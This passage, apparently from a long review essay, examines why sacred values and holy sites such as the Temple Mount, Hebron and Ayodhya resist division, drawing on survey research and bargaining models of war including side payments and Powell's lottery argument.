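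This result contrasts with an earlier survey. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) asked Palestinians aged about 12 to 18 whether their people could recognise the right of the Jewish people to Israel if the benefits were great enough. About 87% answered that Palestinians should not even think about it. The two surveys differ in respondents' ages, dates and wording, and also in method, since people ranking deals cannot answer "never". The estimates from the ranking also assume that people can trade one component of a deal against another, and they are averages, so they can be positive when most people mildly like a deal and a minority finds it intolerable. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw.

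Violence seems to narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, fewer than 30 deals were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. The survey came before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, so the 55 deals it identified may no longer be acceptable to both sides.

*What Sustains Wars* (Atran 2025) reports on a representative survey in Gaza in early 2025, after 15 months of war. Support for Hamas's leaders had fallen, but a majority remained committed to national sovereignty, Islamic law and the right of return. About a fifth were what Atran calls devoted actors, who held Islamic law sacred and felt that their identity was fused with Palestine. Only this group leaned towards making costly sacrifices, including fighting and dying. The results suggest that these commitments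 had survived the devastation. They don't show what Gazans would have accepted in exchange, because people can be strongly attached to a value and still be willing to trade it.

### From answers to conduct

People give up nothing by refusing an imaginary offer. Sheikh and colleagues gave 334 Americans 31 pairs of opposing statements, drawn from a list that ran from "I believe in God" to "I am a Mac", and asked whether any sum would make them switch sides. On average, they said no sum would make them switch on 22 of the 31. Such answers can shift with the order of the questions. In a small study in New York, people claimed about 16 of 20 values as sacred when questions about their religious practice came first, and between 13 and 14 when those questions came afterwards.

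Offering real money is a better test than asking hypothetical questions, and people's hypothetical refusals hold up reasonably well under it. Sheikh and colleagues describe an experiment by Berns and others in which refusing a hypothetical price for a position strongly predicted refusing to auction it off for actual cash. In Atran's example of such an offer, people are paid to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it. Some refuse, even though nobody would ever know they had written it.

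There is less evidence about how people act in the conflicts themselves. Atran's team interviewed fighters on the front line against Islamic State in Iraq and compared what they said about sacrifice with casualties and time at the front. The results suggest devotion can be real, but they are weak evidence of how a settler would respond to an actual treaty. Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iran expanded its nuclear programme as sanctions tightened, but a government might do that for strategic reasons, whatever its people hold sacred. Baron and Leshner say their results don't predict behaviour, since people who call a species priceless may still buy products that help destroy it.

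Stated anger may matter more for its effect on leaders. Cavatorta and colleagues recount that in late 1999 Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, was reportedly willing to withdraw from the Golan Heights in a deal with Syria, but backed away because he thought the public wasn't ready. A survey can measure that kind of anger fairly directly, even if many of the people expressing it would have accepted the withdrawal once it happened.

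## Why holy sites resist division

Offers of money angered many of the people in these surveys, but two faiths could divide a shrine without payment. They could build a wall through it, pray at different hours, or let one side keep the keys while the other guards the gates. Governments and courts have tried all of these. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that such arrangements tend to fail because of what the place means to its worshippers.

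### What makes a place indivisible

Hassner made the argument in a 2003 article, *To Halve and to Hold*. Kono (2017), in *Sacred Space Conflicts*, criticises the article but summarises it in detail. On Kono's reading, a place is indivisible when the people who claim it believe that it has these properties:

- Integrity: the place is one whole, and dividing it would make it worth less.
- Boundary: everyone means the same place, and its edges are clear.
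- Nonfungibility: nothing else could replace it, so no exchange would be fair.

Each property rules out a compromise that might work for farmland. Two farmers can split a field, shift the fence a little, or swap the field for another. A shrine's edge is clear, so neither side can give up a strip along it and still claim to have kept the shrine whole.

Holy sites are indivisible because of what people believe about them, since a wall can go through a mosque as easily as through a warehouse. According to Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds*, the book that grew out of the article, Hassner's model is the judgment of Solomon. Two women claim one baby, and the king proposes to cut it in half, which would leave both with nothing. In the Bible, the proposal ends the dispute because the real mother gives up her claim to save the child. Someone who cared more about a shrine's survival than about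 owning it might do the same, but Hassner is concerned with cases where more than one side needs to own the site.

Fearon traced indivisibility to domestic politics. Hassner replies that if politicians could make and unmake indivisible issues at will, indivisibility should be easier to fix than it is, and nobody could predict which places would cause trouble. Hassner thinks we often can predict this. The updated edition of Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025) surveys ongoing conflicts. According to its summary, Hassner still holds that holy places "cannot be shared or divided as other territories would".

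### Which sites people fight over

Most holy places cause no trouble. Hassner predicts which ones will based on how central a site is to the faith and how closely the community guards it. He calls the second feature exclusivity in the 2003 article and vulnerability in the book.

A central site is one where believers expect the clearest contact with the divine. Many religions rank their sites by centrality, sometimes with numbers. Hassner (2009), in *What Is Sacred Space?*, cites a Muslim tradition in which one prayer in Jerusalem is worth a thousand prayers and one in Mecca a hundred thousand. Few Muslims would treat these numbers as an exchange rate and conclude that a few more prayers in Mecca could make up for the loss of Jerusalem. So people can apparently rank sacred things, even numerically, without regarding them as interchangeable.

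A site is exclusive when the community controls who enters and how they behave. Only the Jewish high priest could enter the innermost room of the Temple in Jerusalem, and only on one day a year. The more rules a site has, the more likely a stranger's presence is to count as an insult. Centrality alone isn't enough to make a site resist division. St. Peter's in Rome is central to Catholics but admits tourists of every faith. Four religions hold Mount Kailash in Tibet sacred, and hardly anyone goes to its peak.

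The two features usually go together. As a holy place acquires walls, priests and rules, it plays a larger role in the community's story, and the community gets better at noticing offences. An ordinary synagogue or mosque has many equivalents and is a much less tempting target.

A site's centrality and exclusivity are a reasonable guide to where trouble is likely, but they may partly result from the dispute they are supposed to explain. A community may tighten its rules because a rival has appeared. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis also suggests that contested sites attract more myths, since each side needs a story to support its claim.

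### Shared buildings in Jerusalem and Hebron

The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem stands where many Christians believe Jesus was crucified and buried. The Greek Orthodox, the Catholics and the Armenians hold most of it, and the Copts, Ethiopians and Syriacs have smaller rights. Ottoman edicts of 1757 and 1852 fixed these rights in an arrangement called the Status Quo. *The Sacred Site in Civil Space* (Burgess, 2004) describes the edicts as setting rules for ritual, cleaning, maintenance and restoration. The churches have therefore divided custody of the chapels and the hours of worship, but not the tomb itself, which the main communities use in turn. None of the churches has sovereignty over the ground.

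The Status Quo still governs the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in 2026. It has not ended hostility between the denominations that share the church, and Greek and Armenian clergy fought there in 2008. Hassner's article describes forced divisions of sacred space as unstable, routinely violent and short-lived, but this one has lasted more than 170 years.

Hassner could answer that such divisions hold until one side sees the balance of power shift, and that none of these churches has had an army in Jerusalem in all that time. He could also answer that the churches are all Christian, so a rival's mass may annoy them without defiling the place. In that case the building lacks the integrity that his definition requires. This second answer is a little too convenient, because integrity explains very little if we can only tell whether worshippers see a site as one whole by watching whether they manage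 to share it.

The shrine at Hebron in the West Bank is a harder test, because the claimants belong to different religions. It stands over a cave where, by tradition, Abraham is buried. Jews call it the Tomb of the Patriarchs and Muslims call it the Ibrahimi Mosque. In February 1994 an Israeli settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot and killed 29 Muslims praying there. Israel then partitioned the interior, gave Jews and Muslims separate entrances, and gave each faith sole use of the whole building on ten days a year. Israeli forces decide who gets in, so the arrangement divides use of the shrine but not control over it.

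The partition still exists in 2026, but the Muslim share looks less secure. In June Israel took over more powers at the site, a move the Palestinian Authority denounced as a violation of international law (Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *Israel seizes Ibrahimi Mosque in West Bank*, 2026). In September Israeli forces kept Palestinians out for at least two days, citing security during Jewish holidays. The Levant Files' *Israeli Settlers Raid Hebron's Ibrahimi Mosque As Closure Enters Second Day* (2026) reports that the mosque's director saw the closure as part of an effort to seize what remained of the site. The Palestinian news agency WAFA (2026) reported another closure to Muslims on 23 October.

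Hebron fits both Hassner's description of a forced division that satisfies nobody and Powell's model, in which a deal may not hold once power shifts. A weaker party has reason to distrust any partition that the stronger one can revise, whether of a shrine or an oil field. So the trouble at Hebron doesn't by itself show that Jews and Muslims find half a shrine worthless. Some of it may come from fear that the division won't last.

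### Prayer and sovereignty on the Temple Mount

The most disputed holy site is a walled platform in Jerusalem's Old City. Jews call it the Temple Mount because both ancient temples stood there. Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif, or Noble Sanctuary. It contains the al-Aqsa mosque and the Dome of the Rock, which is built over the rock from which Muslims believe Muhammad ascended to heaven.

After capturing the area in 1967, Israel claimed sovereignty and kept control of security, but left a Muslim foundation, the Waqf, to run the site. Under the status quo that followed, Jews and Christians may visit but generally may not pray, while Muslims may worship. Sovereignty, custody and visiting hours could be divided, but worship could not. This was easier for Israel to accept at the time because its Chief Rabbis had told Jews to stay away, as Open Magazine's *Stop, Memory* (2026) recounts. They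 thought walking on such holy ground was sacrilege.

Worship at the site is no longer so clearly limited to Muslims. In January 2026 Israeli police began letting Jewish visitors bring one printed page of prayers. On 23 July the national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, led thousands of Jews onto the platform, where they performed rituals even in areas previously reserved for Muslims, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Thousands of Settlers Perform Banned Religious Rituals Across Al-Aqsa* (2026). On 16 August Jewish men prayed there from prayer books. The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books* (2026) quotes a right-wing journalist who called this an "initial experiment" rather than a blanket permit.

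The Palestinian governorate of Jerusalem counted 1,163 Israelis entering over five days in late November, in separate morning and evening slots, according to the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026). The Waqf put attendance at a single Friday prayer that month at about 70,000, roughly sixty times as many, as NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported. A few hundred visitors a day take up little space, but their presence matters a great deal to Muslims if praying there amounts to a claim of ownership, or if Muslims expect the site to be divided as the shrine in Hebron was. Hassner's account of exclusive sites predicts that Muslims would object to a claim of ownership, but expecting division would be a sensible reason to object even for someone who held nothing sacred.

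Lawyers have proposed finer divisions. In August 2000 Ehud Barak consulted Ruth Lapidoth, a law professor, who described several alternatives to ordinary sovereignty, including joint sovereignty and an agreement to suspend claims, as states have done at the South Pole. Breger, in *Moment* (2021), builds on her ideas and separates control of the site into administration, access, prayer, security and dispute resolution. Different parties could then hold different powers while formal title stayed undivided.

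Breger concedes that many people on both sides mainly want to show who is in charge. For them, dividing the practical powers does not address what they care about. Even names can matter this much. Kono retells Hassner's account of the 2000 Camp David talks, in which Yasser Arafat broke off a discussion because US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had called the site the Temple Mount.

### The court cases over Ayodhya

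Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at Ayodhya in northern India, on a spot where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood from the sixteenth century. In the 1850s, after fighting at the site, the British colonial authorities put up a fence. Muslims prayed inside the mosque and Hindus at a platform in the outer courtyard. This arrangement lasted until 1949, when someone placed Hindu idols inside the mosque. In December 1992 a crowd of Hindu nationalists tore the building down.

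In 2010 the High Court in Allahabad tried division again, splitting the disputed 2.77 acres equally among a Muslim board, a Hindu religious order and the infant Ram, a deity whom Indian law treats as a person able to own property. None of them had asked for a three-way split, and they appealed. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in 2011. In 2019 it awarded the entire plot to the deity for a temple and ordered the government to give the Muslim board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

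In 2026 Hindus alone hold the land, have custody of it and worship there. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presided over the consecration of the new temple in January 2024. Construction of the replacement mosque had not begun by late 2025. The Muslim board had accepted the five acres, although other Muslim organisations objected to the exchange. The new plot is almost twice the size of the old one, but the extra land does little to satisfy people who think that a mosque's site can't be exchanged.

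The appeals fit Hassner's view that claimants reject partition. But the 2010 split never took effect, so we don't know how it would have worked. The colonial fence, however, divided the same ground between the same religions for about ninety years. Perhaps Hindus and Muslims resented it throughout but lacked the power to change it. Or the site may have become much harder to divide during the twentieth century, long after it acquired its religious meaning. Cesari (2021) supports the second explanation in *Time, Power, and Religion*, arguing that at both Ayodhya and the Temple Mount, the sacredness of the nation has displaced the religious meaning of the site.

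### Do leaders make a place indivisible?

Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, offers a theory of how such a change could happen. A leader in a territorial dispute has to justify the claim, and picks the argument most likely to win support. The argument appeals to some groups and puts off others, so the leader ends up allied with those it convinced. The leader may then be unable to admit that the other side has a legitimate claim. When this happens on both sides, their demands can't be reconciled, and the territory is indivisible in practice. Goddard thinks leaders choose their arguments strategically but don't intend this result.

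Goddard's own example is Palestine under British rule. Zionist leaders argued that Britain had promised them a homeland, while Arab leaders insisted on an independent state in all of Palestine. *Dividing the Holy City* quotes the British commission that proposed partition in the 1930s on the grounds that "half a loaf is better than no bread". That argument is less persuasive to people who have spent years explaining why all of the land is rightfully theirs.

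Hassner and Goddard agree that some sites are very hard to divide, but they disagree about what would change that. If the difficulty comes from religious meaning, it should change slowly, as doctrine does, but if it comes from the way leaders argue, the same site could become more or less divisible within a generation.

The recent history of the Temple Mount seems to fit Goddard's account better. The site was already the holiest place in Judaism in 1967, but the chief rabbis told Jews to keep out then, and a government minister now leads them in. Breger quotes two rabbis who argued in 2010 that Jews should visit regularly, because negotiators would otherwise have no reason to treat the place as non-negotiable. This is a clear case of people trying to make a site indivisible. Still, the rabbis could only make this argument about a place that Jews already revered, and Hassner's theory, unlike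 Goddard's, explains why politicians so often pick shrines.

Even if leaders make a place indivisible, they may not be able to make it divisible again. The political scientist Monica Toft, whom Sosis quotes, sees no practical difference between natural and constructed indivisibility unless constructed beliefs are easy to change. But Goddard's theory suggests that mediators should worry about what leaders say long before anyone proposes a division.

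### Is sacred land easier to divide than a shrine?

The anthropologist Sosis thinks Hassner treats two kinds of place as one. A shrine has walls, and people keep it holy through ritual and rules about behaviour. Sacred land, such as a homeland or a holy city, has vague edges, and people farm it, litter it and build sewers under it without making it any less holy. Sosis infers that believers have in mind both an ideal land that nobody may divide and an actual territory, which can be divided. For example, Jews say "next year in Jerusalem" even though they might only plan to visit West Jerusalem. A peace deal could therefore divide the territory as long as it left the ideal intact.

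Sosis gives some good evidence that people can adjust. Israeli governments had proclaimed since 1972 that Gaza was united with Israel for ever, but Israel handed over its administration in the 1990s and removed its settlers in 2005. When Sosis did fieldwork in the Israeli town of Tzfat, his informants told him that the holy men buried there and in nearby Meron protected both towns from attack. After a suicide bomber killed nine people at the Meron junction in 2002, his informants explained that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders.

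The Meron story shows that boundaries can move, but these believers moved one to protect a belief, not to make a concession. Vague boundaries can also let a claim grow. Kono points out that some settlers and their American Christian supporters regard the entire West Bank as holy, and thinks a sacred space could in principle extend to the whole planet or beyond. The separation between ideal and actual land may be weakest among the people who matter most to an agreement. The absolutists among the settlers whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed lived on the land they refused to give up.

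Sosis's argument also applies less to shrines than its title might suggest, because he grants that shrines and sacred objects generally are indivisible. If so, negotiators could agree to divide Jerusalem and still fail to agree on the Temple Mount.

There is little statistical evidence on whether disputes over symbolic land are harder to settle. If such land were indivisible, disputes over it should turn violent sooner and end in agreement less often. Sosis quotes the political scientist Barbara Walter, who observed that the most intractable civil wars of the late twentieth century were about territory. But most territorial disputes don't involve sacred land, so her observation is weak evidence that sacredness makes disputes harder to settle. Sosis also cites a 2005 study of territorial claims by Paul Hensel and Sara Mitchell to counter the pessimistic view.

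Even with better data, researchers who code land as sacred after a long conflict may be recording an effect of the conflict, as we would expect from Goddard's theory. Lists of disputes also leave out the shrines that neighbours of different faiths share peacefully, so we can't tell from them how often two faiths that want the same shrine fail to share it. Anthropologists do study shared shrines. Bowman, in *Shared Shrines and the Discourse of Clashing Civilisations*, compares cases of sharing with cases of refusal to find out what sabotages sharing.

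## Whether an indivisible prize rules out agreement

Even if two faiths would get nothing from half a shrine, they don't have to fight over it. One could take the whole shrine and the other could get something else, or they could let chance decide. Bargaining theorists disagree about whether indivisibility can still explain any wars, given these alternatives.

### Paying the side that goes without

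In 1995 Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle leave states with nothing to agree on, but thought that side payments or linked issues would usually make agreement possible. In the earlier case, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. A could instead take the whole prize and pay B. B expects 0.32 from fighting, so it needs at least that much. A expects 0.48, so it would pay up to 0.52 for a prize worth 1. The range of acceptable payments is 0.2 wide, the same as the range of acceptable splits if the prize were divisible.

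States have paid each other for territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Negotiators can also link disputes, so that each side gets all of one thing and none of another. Fearon thinks such deals became harder with the rise of nationalism, because voters and soldiers came to care about land that princes had once bought and sold. Domestic politics also ruled out having two kings of Spain take turns on the throne, because that would have broken too many conventions.

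Fearon concludes that a prize's own nature rarely makes it indivisible. That is probably right, but it doesn't help a negotiator much, because a government can't sell a shrine if the public would bring it down for doing so. A payment to the treasury does little for the worshippers who lose the site, and the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed grew angrier when a deal included money. Side payments work best for goods that are indivisible but not sacred.

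Toft (2001) argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* that beliefs about land can make negotiations fail when an ethnic minority demands sovereignty over the territory where it lives and the state sees that territory as indivisible. Toft expects war to be less likely if only one of these conditions holds, so a state's belief that its land is indivisible does not by itself make talks fail.

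### Powell's lottery

Powell replied to this literature in 2006 with an argument that needs no payment at all:

- A war over an indivisible prize ends with one side holding all of it, and each side has some probability of being the winner.
- Fighting destroys part of the prize's value.
- The two sides could draw lots instead, with the same probabilities as the war.
- A draw destroys nothing, so each side expects more from it than from the war.

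In the example, fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A random draw that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. However many battles and broken truces a war involves, both sides would prefer a draw with the same odds, because it avoids the losses from fighting.

Even when a prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. According to Powell, the obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to respect the result. Similarly, two firms in a contract dispute save legal fees by going to arbitration if their chances there are about the same as in court, but they gain little if the loser can sue anyway. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem, and recognises only commitment problems and private information as broad explanations for war between rational states.

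### The odds, and how people feel about risk

Powell assumes that both sides know A's chances of winning, but his argument still holds if they disagree somewhat. Suppose each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.48 from war, so both still prefer an even draw, worth 0.5. But if each puts its own chances at 70%, each expects 0.56, and no draw can offer both that much. This disagreement would also prevent them from agreeing to split a divisible prize. Fearon adds that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement implies that at least one side has private information or is reasoning badly.

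The parties would still have to negotiate the odds of the draw. With these costs of fighting, a draw with equal chances satisfies the stronger side only if its chance of winning a war is no more than 62.5%. A side with a 90% chance of winning would demand at least a 72% chance in the draw. It might be hard to persuade the weaker faith that the draw was fair, since the odds would depend on the size of the armies, not on who had the better claim.

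The figures also assume that a 60% chance of the prize is worth 60% of the prize, but many people dislike risk and a few enjoy it. Fearon originally thought that leaders who enjoy risk might have no bargaining range, though he doubted that many such leaders exist. He later pointed out to Powell that the lottery argument covers them too, because a leader who would gamble on a war can take the same gamble in a lottery without the destruction. Attitudes to risk affect how much a leader values the war and the lottery, but the lottery remains the better option.

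However, the draw has to match everything the war offers, including what happens while it lasts. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) describe how the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka from 1983, eventually lost but held territory for more than two decades, with their own capital, courts and bank. An immediate coin toss would not have given them those decades of control. Under a fair substitute for such a war, the present holder would keep the prize for as long as the fighting would have lasted, and the two sides would draw lots only after that.

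### Drawing lots for something sacred

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a religious holy site as its example of an indivisible prize. It repeats Fearon's argument that the claimants could draw lots. Believers might not accept a lottery, however.

A draw is not a taboo tradeoff as psychologists define it, because nobody exchanges the shrine for money or anything else ordinary. Each side risks losing the shrine for a chance of getting it. But a faith that enters the draw concedes that its rival could rightfully end up with the site. Leaders of the kind Goddard describes, who have spent years denying that the rival has any legitimate claim, could hardly agree to that. Believers may also see a moral difference between losing a shrine in battle and losing it in a draw, because they would have agreed to the draw.

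Believers don't always find chance too profane for sacred matters, and religious traditions have often used lots for holy things. In the Book of Joshua, the tribes of Israel receive their portions of the promised land by lot. The Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope by having a blindfolded boy draw one of three names. The Book of Proverbs recommends lots for disputes between powerful people: "The lot causeth contentions to cease, and parteth between the mighty."

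In these cases, though, the participants share a religion and take the result to be God's decision. Two rival faiths would not have this in common. Each might expect God to favour it, which would make both more willing to enter the draw, but the loser could then conclude that somebody had cheated. The Gospel of John has a closer match for Powell's argument, in which the soldiers at the crucifixion cast lots for Jesus's tunic because it is woven in one piece and they don't want to tear it. The lottery works even though the tunic is indivisible, but the soldiers don't regard the tunic as sacred.

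An experiment like the one in the West Bank and Gaza could test this more directly. Researchers could show some absolutists a peace deal that awards a disputed site by lottery, and show others a deal that gives the site to the other side. If the lottery made people angrier even though it gave their side a chance of winning, the procedure itself would be part of what offended them.

### When people value the fight itself

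Fearon mentions that war might not be wasteful if states enjoy fighting for its own sake. Few do, but a believer may think it is a duty to defend a shrine, and better to fight and lose than to give it up peacefully. In the example, the two sides together save 0.2 by avoiding war. If fighting is worth 0.1 to each, that saving disappears, and if it is worth more, no draw can satisfy both. Dividing the prize wouldn't help, because their demands would still add up to more than the whole.

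The "devoted actors" in Atran's Gaza survey may value fighting in this way. *Towards an Economic Theory of Destabilization War* (Gries and Haake, 2016) also connects unusually long civil conflicts with parties that follow an "irrevocable religious or ideological truth". Such a party might reject every peaceful procedure because its rules require it to resist. But we can't infer this from continued fighting alone, since the party may also distrust its enemy.

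### Why the loser would accept the result

Suppose both faiths agree to draw lots and B wins. A then has nothing, but could still expect 0.48 from a war. If A had won, B could have expected 0.32 from a war. The loser has a reason to attack as soon as the result is known, and both sides can see this before they draw.

Splitting a divisible prize avoids this problem. If A holds 0.55 and B holds 0.45, each has more than it could expect from fighting, so neither wants to attack the next day. Powell is right to call the obstacle a commitment problem, but in this example it exists only because the prize is indivisible, which rules out the self-enforcing agreements and leaves only those that need someone to enforce them.

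A side that loses a coin toss still has the army it had before, while a side that loses a war often can't keep fighting. Powell's model takes the extreme case and assumes that war eliminates the loser. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) gives a less extreme account, in which destruction lowers what either side could gain from more fighting, until peace can hold. War may therefore produce a lasting settlement where a coin toss couldn't.

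The winner of a draw might protect itself with walls and a garrison. In Fearon's version of the model, each side bears its own costs of war. If A's costs equal 0.12 of the shrine's value, A will leave the winner alone once its chance of retaking the shrine falls below 12%. But the prospect of losing that chance gives A a reason not to hand the shrine over in the first place. The parties could also leave deposits with an outsider, which the loser would forfeit by attacking. A's deposit would have to be worth at least 0.48 of the shrine's value to A, and B's at least 0.32 to B. The parties would need to trust the outsider and to have some other good comparable in value to the shrine, but people with sacred values deny that any such good exists.

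Repeated draws are easier to enforce. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided costly wars with one another by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A family that lost one contract could hope for the next. Suppose the two faiths draw every year for a year's use of the shrine, with A's chance always 0.6. If A loses this year, it can attack and expect 0.48, or wait for draws worth 0.6 a year from next year on. Waiting is at least as good if A values each year's benefits at 80% or more of the previous year's, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The threshold for B is also 80%. This works only if a year in possession doesn't make the holder much harder to dislodge.

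Taking turns also requires that a year's use is worth having. A party with a threshold value, which gets nothing from a share below some minimum, may want the shrine permanently or not at all. And parties can't take turns over whether to build a temple where a mosque stood.

Inside a state, courts can award the whole prize to one side and enforce the result. At Ayodhya, the Muslim board accepted replacement land after it lost the entire plot in court. This supports Powell's comparison with arbitration, although the mosque had been destroyed long before the ruling. It gives weaker support for drawing lots, because India's Supreme Court gave reasons for its decision, and litigants who accept a reasoned judgment might not accept the result of a lottery.

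### Patience and the cost of standing guard

The yearly draw depends on patience, but Toft has argued that patience on both sides makes bargaining fail. Spaniel and colleagues report that one of her examples is Osama bin Laden, who spoke of a struggle lasting hundreds of years. A movement that thinks in centuries may be willing to lose a generation to war if it expects to win eventually. By contrast, *Indivisibility, Fairness, Farsightedness and their Implications for Security* suggests that peace deals may break down because the parties discount the future heavily, and so undervalue the reputation they would gain by keeping their word.

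Spaniel and colleagues dispute Toft's claim with a model in which the parties hold fixed shares of the prize while they fight. In this model, war is always avoidable if both sides are equally patient, but it may not be if one is much more patient than the other. Suppose a war would last five years and A would win it with probability 0.9, but A would hold only a fifth of the prize in the meantime. Each side also loses 5% of the prize's value a year by fighting. If A values each year at 95% of the previous one and B at only 70%, A demands at least 73% of the prize and B at least 64%, so no split satisfies both. B would probably lose the war, but it cares mostly about the next few years, when it would hold most of the prize. If B were as patient as A, it would settle for about 25%, and the two could agree.

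Long horizons can still lead to war when power is shifting. Suppose, in Powell's model with endless rounds, that a rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first year and stay there, and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. The declining side prefers to attack at once if it values each year at more than about 79% of the last. A less patient state would take what it could get this year and accept a smaller share later. So Toft may be right about some patient parties, particularly those who expect to become weaker, but patience alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause war.

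Patience also matters if peace is expensive. Powell points out that many models of war leave out the cost of the soldiers who deter an attack. Suppose each side must spend 0.12 of the prize's yearly value to guard its share. Peace then leaves 0.76 to divide, while a war that destroys a fifth of the prize leaves 0.80, provided the winner can send its soldiers home. No division of 0.76 can give A the 0.48 and B the 0.32 that they expect from war.

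If the damage from war comes all at once, a more patient government has more reason to fight. Guarding at that rate uses up 0.24 a year in total, so twelve and a half years of it use up as much as a war that destroys three years' worth of the prize. A government that cares only about the next election keeps paying the guards, but one that looks fifty years ahead may lose less by fighting now. In practice, winners often have other enemies and keep their armies, so war saves less than this suggests. Spaniel and colleagues also mention Slantchev's work on a related danger, in which the debts states take on to build military power lead to war.

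The cost of guarding affects divisible prizes as much as indivisible ones. Two states that split an oil field may need just as many soldiers as two faiths that share a shrine. Outsiders can help by paying for the guards, as long as neither side suspects the guards of working for the other.

### Which indivisible goods remain a problem

Indivisibility alone shouldn't cause a war if the claimants will accept money for the good or take turns using it. Fearon's arguments cover a construction contract and, where politics allows such a deal, a province. If the claimants insist on permanent possession but will accept a lottery, Powell's solution is enough, provided a court or some other power can enforce the result. Disagreement about the odds, a taste for fighting and the cost of guards can still lead to war, but they could also do so if the prize were money.

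Two difficulties are more specific to indivisible prizes. Nobody may be able to enforce a result that gives one side nothing, and the claimants may regard the lottery itself as a betrayal. An outside guarantor could solve the first problem but would not ease the second. The dispute over the Temple Mount has both. It is hard to think of a power that could make either Israel or the Muslim claimants give up the whole site after losing a lottery, and their leaders would first have to explain why they had been willing to risk it.

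## Settlements that put no price on what is sacred

Leaders who take money for a shrine accept that it has a price, and those who enter a lottery for it accept that someone else could own it. Negotiators can avoid both admissions in at least four ways. They can ask each side to give up something sacred, so that neither side trades a sacred thing for money or other ordinary goods. They can offer a symbolic concession, such as an apology, which acknowledges the other side's sacred value without buying it. They can describe the same exchange in different words. Or they can ask an authority, usually a religious one, to rule that the sacred value doesn't require what its holders have been demanding.

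### One sacred value for another

Exchanging one sacred value for another is a tragic tradeoff, and people tend to forgive a leader who agonises over one. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) gives two historical examples. Abraham Lincoln was willing to postpone the emancipation of slaves to save the Union. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition of Palestine that left out Jerusalem and Judea because it would give the Jews a state. Both men meant the delay to be temporary, but Ben-Gurion later argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza, so a postponement can apparently become more lasting.

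Enemies can postpone claims against each other too. Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, offered Israel a ten-year truce, or *hudna*, if it withdrew from all the land it had captured in 1967 and a Palestinian state was established in the West Bank and Gaza. At various times he said that the truce could be renewed for up to a hundred years. Hamas could have kept its principles while living beside Israel, because it would never have had to recognise it. But a postponed claim can be revived, so the other side has to trust that nobody will revive it. Many Israelis suspected that Hamas would use the truce to prepare an attack, and the attack of October 2023 must have strengthened that suspicion.

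Appealing to a larger sacred good doesn't always help, either. Atran and Axelrod describe surveys of more than 1,200 Palestinians that asked about delaying a suicide bombing. Respondents who didn't see political compromise as a violation of sacred values were more willing to delay the bombing to save a whole family than to help a sick father alone, but those who did see it that way tended to have the opposite preference. Atran and Axelrod suggest that this second group saw caring for a father as a competing duty but protecting the family from retaliation as cowardice, though this is a guess about motives.

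### Apologies and other gestures

In the surveys by Ginges and colleagues, symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry. In February and March 2007, Atran and Axelrod's team put similar questions to leaders of Hamas, its rival Fatah, and Israel. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. He rejected it more emphatically when it included American aid for rebuilding, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

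The team asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider two states along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said "OK", but also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Ben Gurion Airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

Atran and Axelrod conclude that leaders respond much as their publics do, except that leaders treat a gesture only as the start of negotiation over material terms. This is plausible, but politicians risk little by telling visiting researchers what they might consider. Netanyahu returned to office in 2009 and has since publicly opposed a Palestinian state.

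Germany's reparations to Israel show the same order of events in a deal that went through. The new state was desperately short of money but refused to discuss any sum until West Germany publicly expressed contrition for the murder of the Jews. In September 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to the German parliament, while claiming that most Germans had abominated the crimes. Atran and Axelrod call the concession half-hearted, but it was enough to start the talks. After the speech, Israel could present the money as reparation rather than as the price of forgiveness. Some Israelis did not accept this, and when their parliament debated the deal in January 1952, protesters stirred up by Menachem Begin threw stones at the building.

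The easiest gestures to make are those that mean much more to the recipient than to the giver. In 1971 an American table tennis team went to China and lost match after match. Americans hardly cared, but the sport was a matter of national prestige for the Chinese, and the visit helped to restore relations. India and Pakistan couldn't do the same with cricket, because both care about it. A gesture is harder to make when it touches the giver's own sacred values. Many Muslims would welcome a French decision to let girls wear headscarves in state schools. An American might think this trivial to grant, but many French people regard the ban as a defence of equality.

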